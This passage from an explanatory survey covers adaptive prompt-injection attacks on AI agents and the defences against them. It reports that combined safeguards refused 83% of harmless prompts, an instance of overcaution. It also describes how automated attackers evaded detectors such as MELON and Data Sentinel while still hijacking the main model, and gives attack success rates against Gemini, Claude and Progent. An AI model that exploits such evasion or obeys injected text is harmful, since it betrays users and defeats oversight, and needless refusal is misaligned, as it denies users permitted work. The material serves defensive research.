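MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a neutral task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, the text it read probably caused that action, and MELON flags an attack. The search reached a 76% success rate without a description of the defence. With one, it found texts that affected only the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

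The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, was trained with a min-max objective, which protects only against attacks that the simulated attacker can find. It prompts a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure to repeat the key as a sign of attack. The reinforcement learning attacker found texts that let the detector repeat the key but still switched the main model to the attacker's task, which the main model performed with over 80% accuracy.

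*The Attacker Moves Second* concludes that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise, and that only attacks optimised during training have produced meaningful robustness. The evidence for the second claim comes from image classifiers. The paper didn't test the jointly trained models of Liu and colleagues or Paulus and colleagues.

On 29 combinations of task, model and defence, the search succeeded in 69% of cases and people in 100%. But the 100% counts a case as a success if any participant succeeded, and up to several hundred people attempted each case, while the search had one run of at most 800 queries. Only three people attempted all 29 cases. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Large groups of people are clearly still useful for finding attacks, but the typical participant was probably no better than the search.

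Some defences helped more than the overall conclusion suggests. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of cases without a defence and in 47% with Spotlighting. But results varied a lot between runs, and the team expects that more attempts would break this model too.

Developers often combine safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. If two safeguards each let through 20% of attacks and fail independently, together they let through 4%. If their failures have a correlation of 0.6, they let through 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 13.6%.

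Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on a small open model. An evolutionary attack succeeded 74% of the time without safeguards and 3% of the time against a guard model that checks prompts and replies. Five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference. A different attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort. Together, the seven safeguards refused 83% of harmless prompts chosen to look suspicious.

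### Developers that attack their own models

Large developers now run adaptive attacks as a routine part of training. Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind first tested a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defences against prompt injection. In every setting, at least one of three automated attacks produced a text that worked in over 70% of test conversations. Creating a highly successful text cost less than $10.

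They then tested eight defences, first with texts optimised against the undefended model and then with texts optimised against each defence. The adaptive attacks did at least as well in 16 of the 24 combinations of attack and defence. They did worse in the other eight, which is a sign that the search had failed. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defences misdirected the search, much as obfuscated gradients do with images.

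To retrain the model, the team generates thousands of successful attacks in varied conversations. It then adds a warning to the prompt, has the model answer again, and keeps the answers that ignore the attack and complete the user's task. The team fine-tunes the model to give such answers without the warning. It also uses reinforcement learning, and tests the retrained model on tools that did not appear in the training attacks.

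Shi and colleagues report that this made Gemini 2.5 harder to attack without noticeably harming its other abilities. They don't think it is enough on its own, because nobody can list every possible attack. They also found that more capable models are sometimes easier to attack, because a model that follows instructions better may also follow the attacker's.

OpenAI has a similar programme for the agent in its Atlas browser, which can click and type on web pages for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes automated attackers that look for weaknesses before criminals exploit them. According to ITPro, OpenAI trains the attacker by reinforcement learning and keeps retraining its agents against the best version of it, giving priority to attacks that still work. The company calls this a rapid response loop. OpenAI thus acts partly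 as a leader, preparing for attacks before release, and partly as a follower, reacting to new ones.

OpenAI has said that prompt injection, much like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* cites Anthropic's figures for adaptive prompt injections against coding agents using Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. The success rate rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The lower observed rate suggests that some cases are much harder to attack than others.

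### Restricting what an agent may do

The main alternative to training is to limit the agent's actions with ordinary program code outside the model. The code checks each action before the agent carries it out, and no text can persuade it to change the rules. If C is the set of actions that the code permits, then for any text a,

harm caused by a ≤ the largest harm that any sequence of actions in C can cause.

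The defender doesn't need to find the attacker's best response to use this bound. For example, an agent that can read email and save drafts, but can't send or delete anything, won't forward private mail no matter how cleverly an attacker writes. But it also can't send mail when the user wants it to.

Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich developed CaMeL, which reduces this drawback by deriving the plan from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text. It also tracks where each piece of data came from and who may receive it. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses*, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack of the kind it covers succeeded. *The Attacker Moves Second* left out such defences because its attacks would certainly have failed in most of the selected tasks, but it notes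 that these defences suit only a limited range of work.

Progent checks every tool call against a list of rules. Its designers reported that it reduced attack success on AgentDojo's fixed attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses*, which the security company LaunchSafe published in June 2026, retested it with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The adaptive attack targeted Progent's weakest part, a language model that writes and updates the rules. It disguised the harmful action as a routine step to try to get this model to permit it. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

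| Type of task | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Slack messages | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Office work | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one, so it was not a best response. An attacker who chose the better attack for each type of task would have averaged 4.8%, still far below 25.8%, but a stronger search might find more effective attacks. LaunchSafe also sells security tools built on this approach, so independent tests would be valuable. With Progent, the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%, and each task took about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

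Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, separates what code can guarantee from what it can't. His system gives each source a trust level, with the operator's instructions at the top and web pages at the bottom. Anything that combines several sources takes the lowest of their levels, and an action goes ahead only if the inputs that control it are trusted enough. He proves that under these rules untrusted text can never authorise an action or change which task the system performs.

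Untrusted text can still influence what the model writes. To reduce this, the system has the model remove commands from less trusted text before using it. Together with clear source labels, this raised the share of failed attacks from 27% to 94% on a held-out test with the open model Gemma 4 26B. Under adaptive attack the share was 87%, and the limits on actions held every time.

Both the proof and the protection in practice depend on correct trust levels. If a user pastes in a stranger's text, it may get the same authority as the user's own words. Restricting the agent's actions also does little to prevent false claims in a summary, which can mislead the user even if the agent does nothing forbidden.

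Some tasks also require the agent to act on outside text. If a user asks an agent to pay the invoices in their inbox, the rules must permit payments, and an attacker can send a false invoice. Developers can have the user approve each payment, but people who approve many requests tend to stop reading them carefully.
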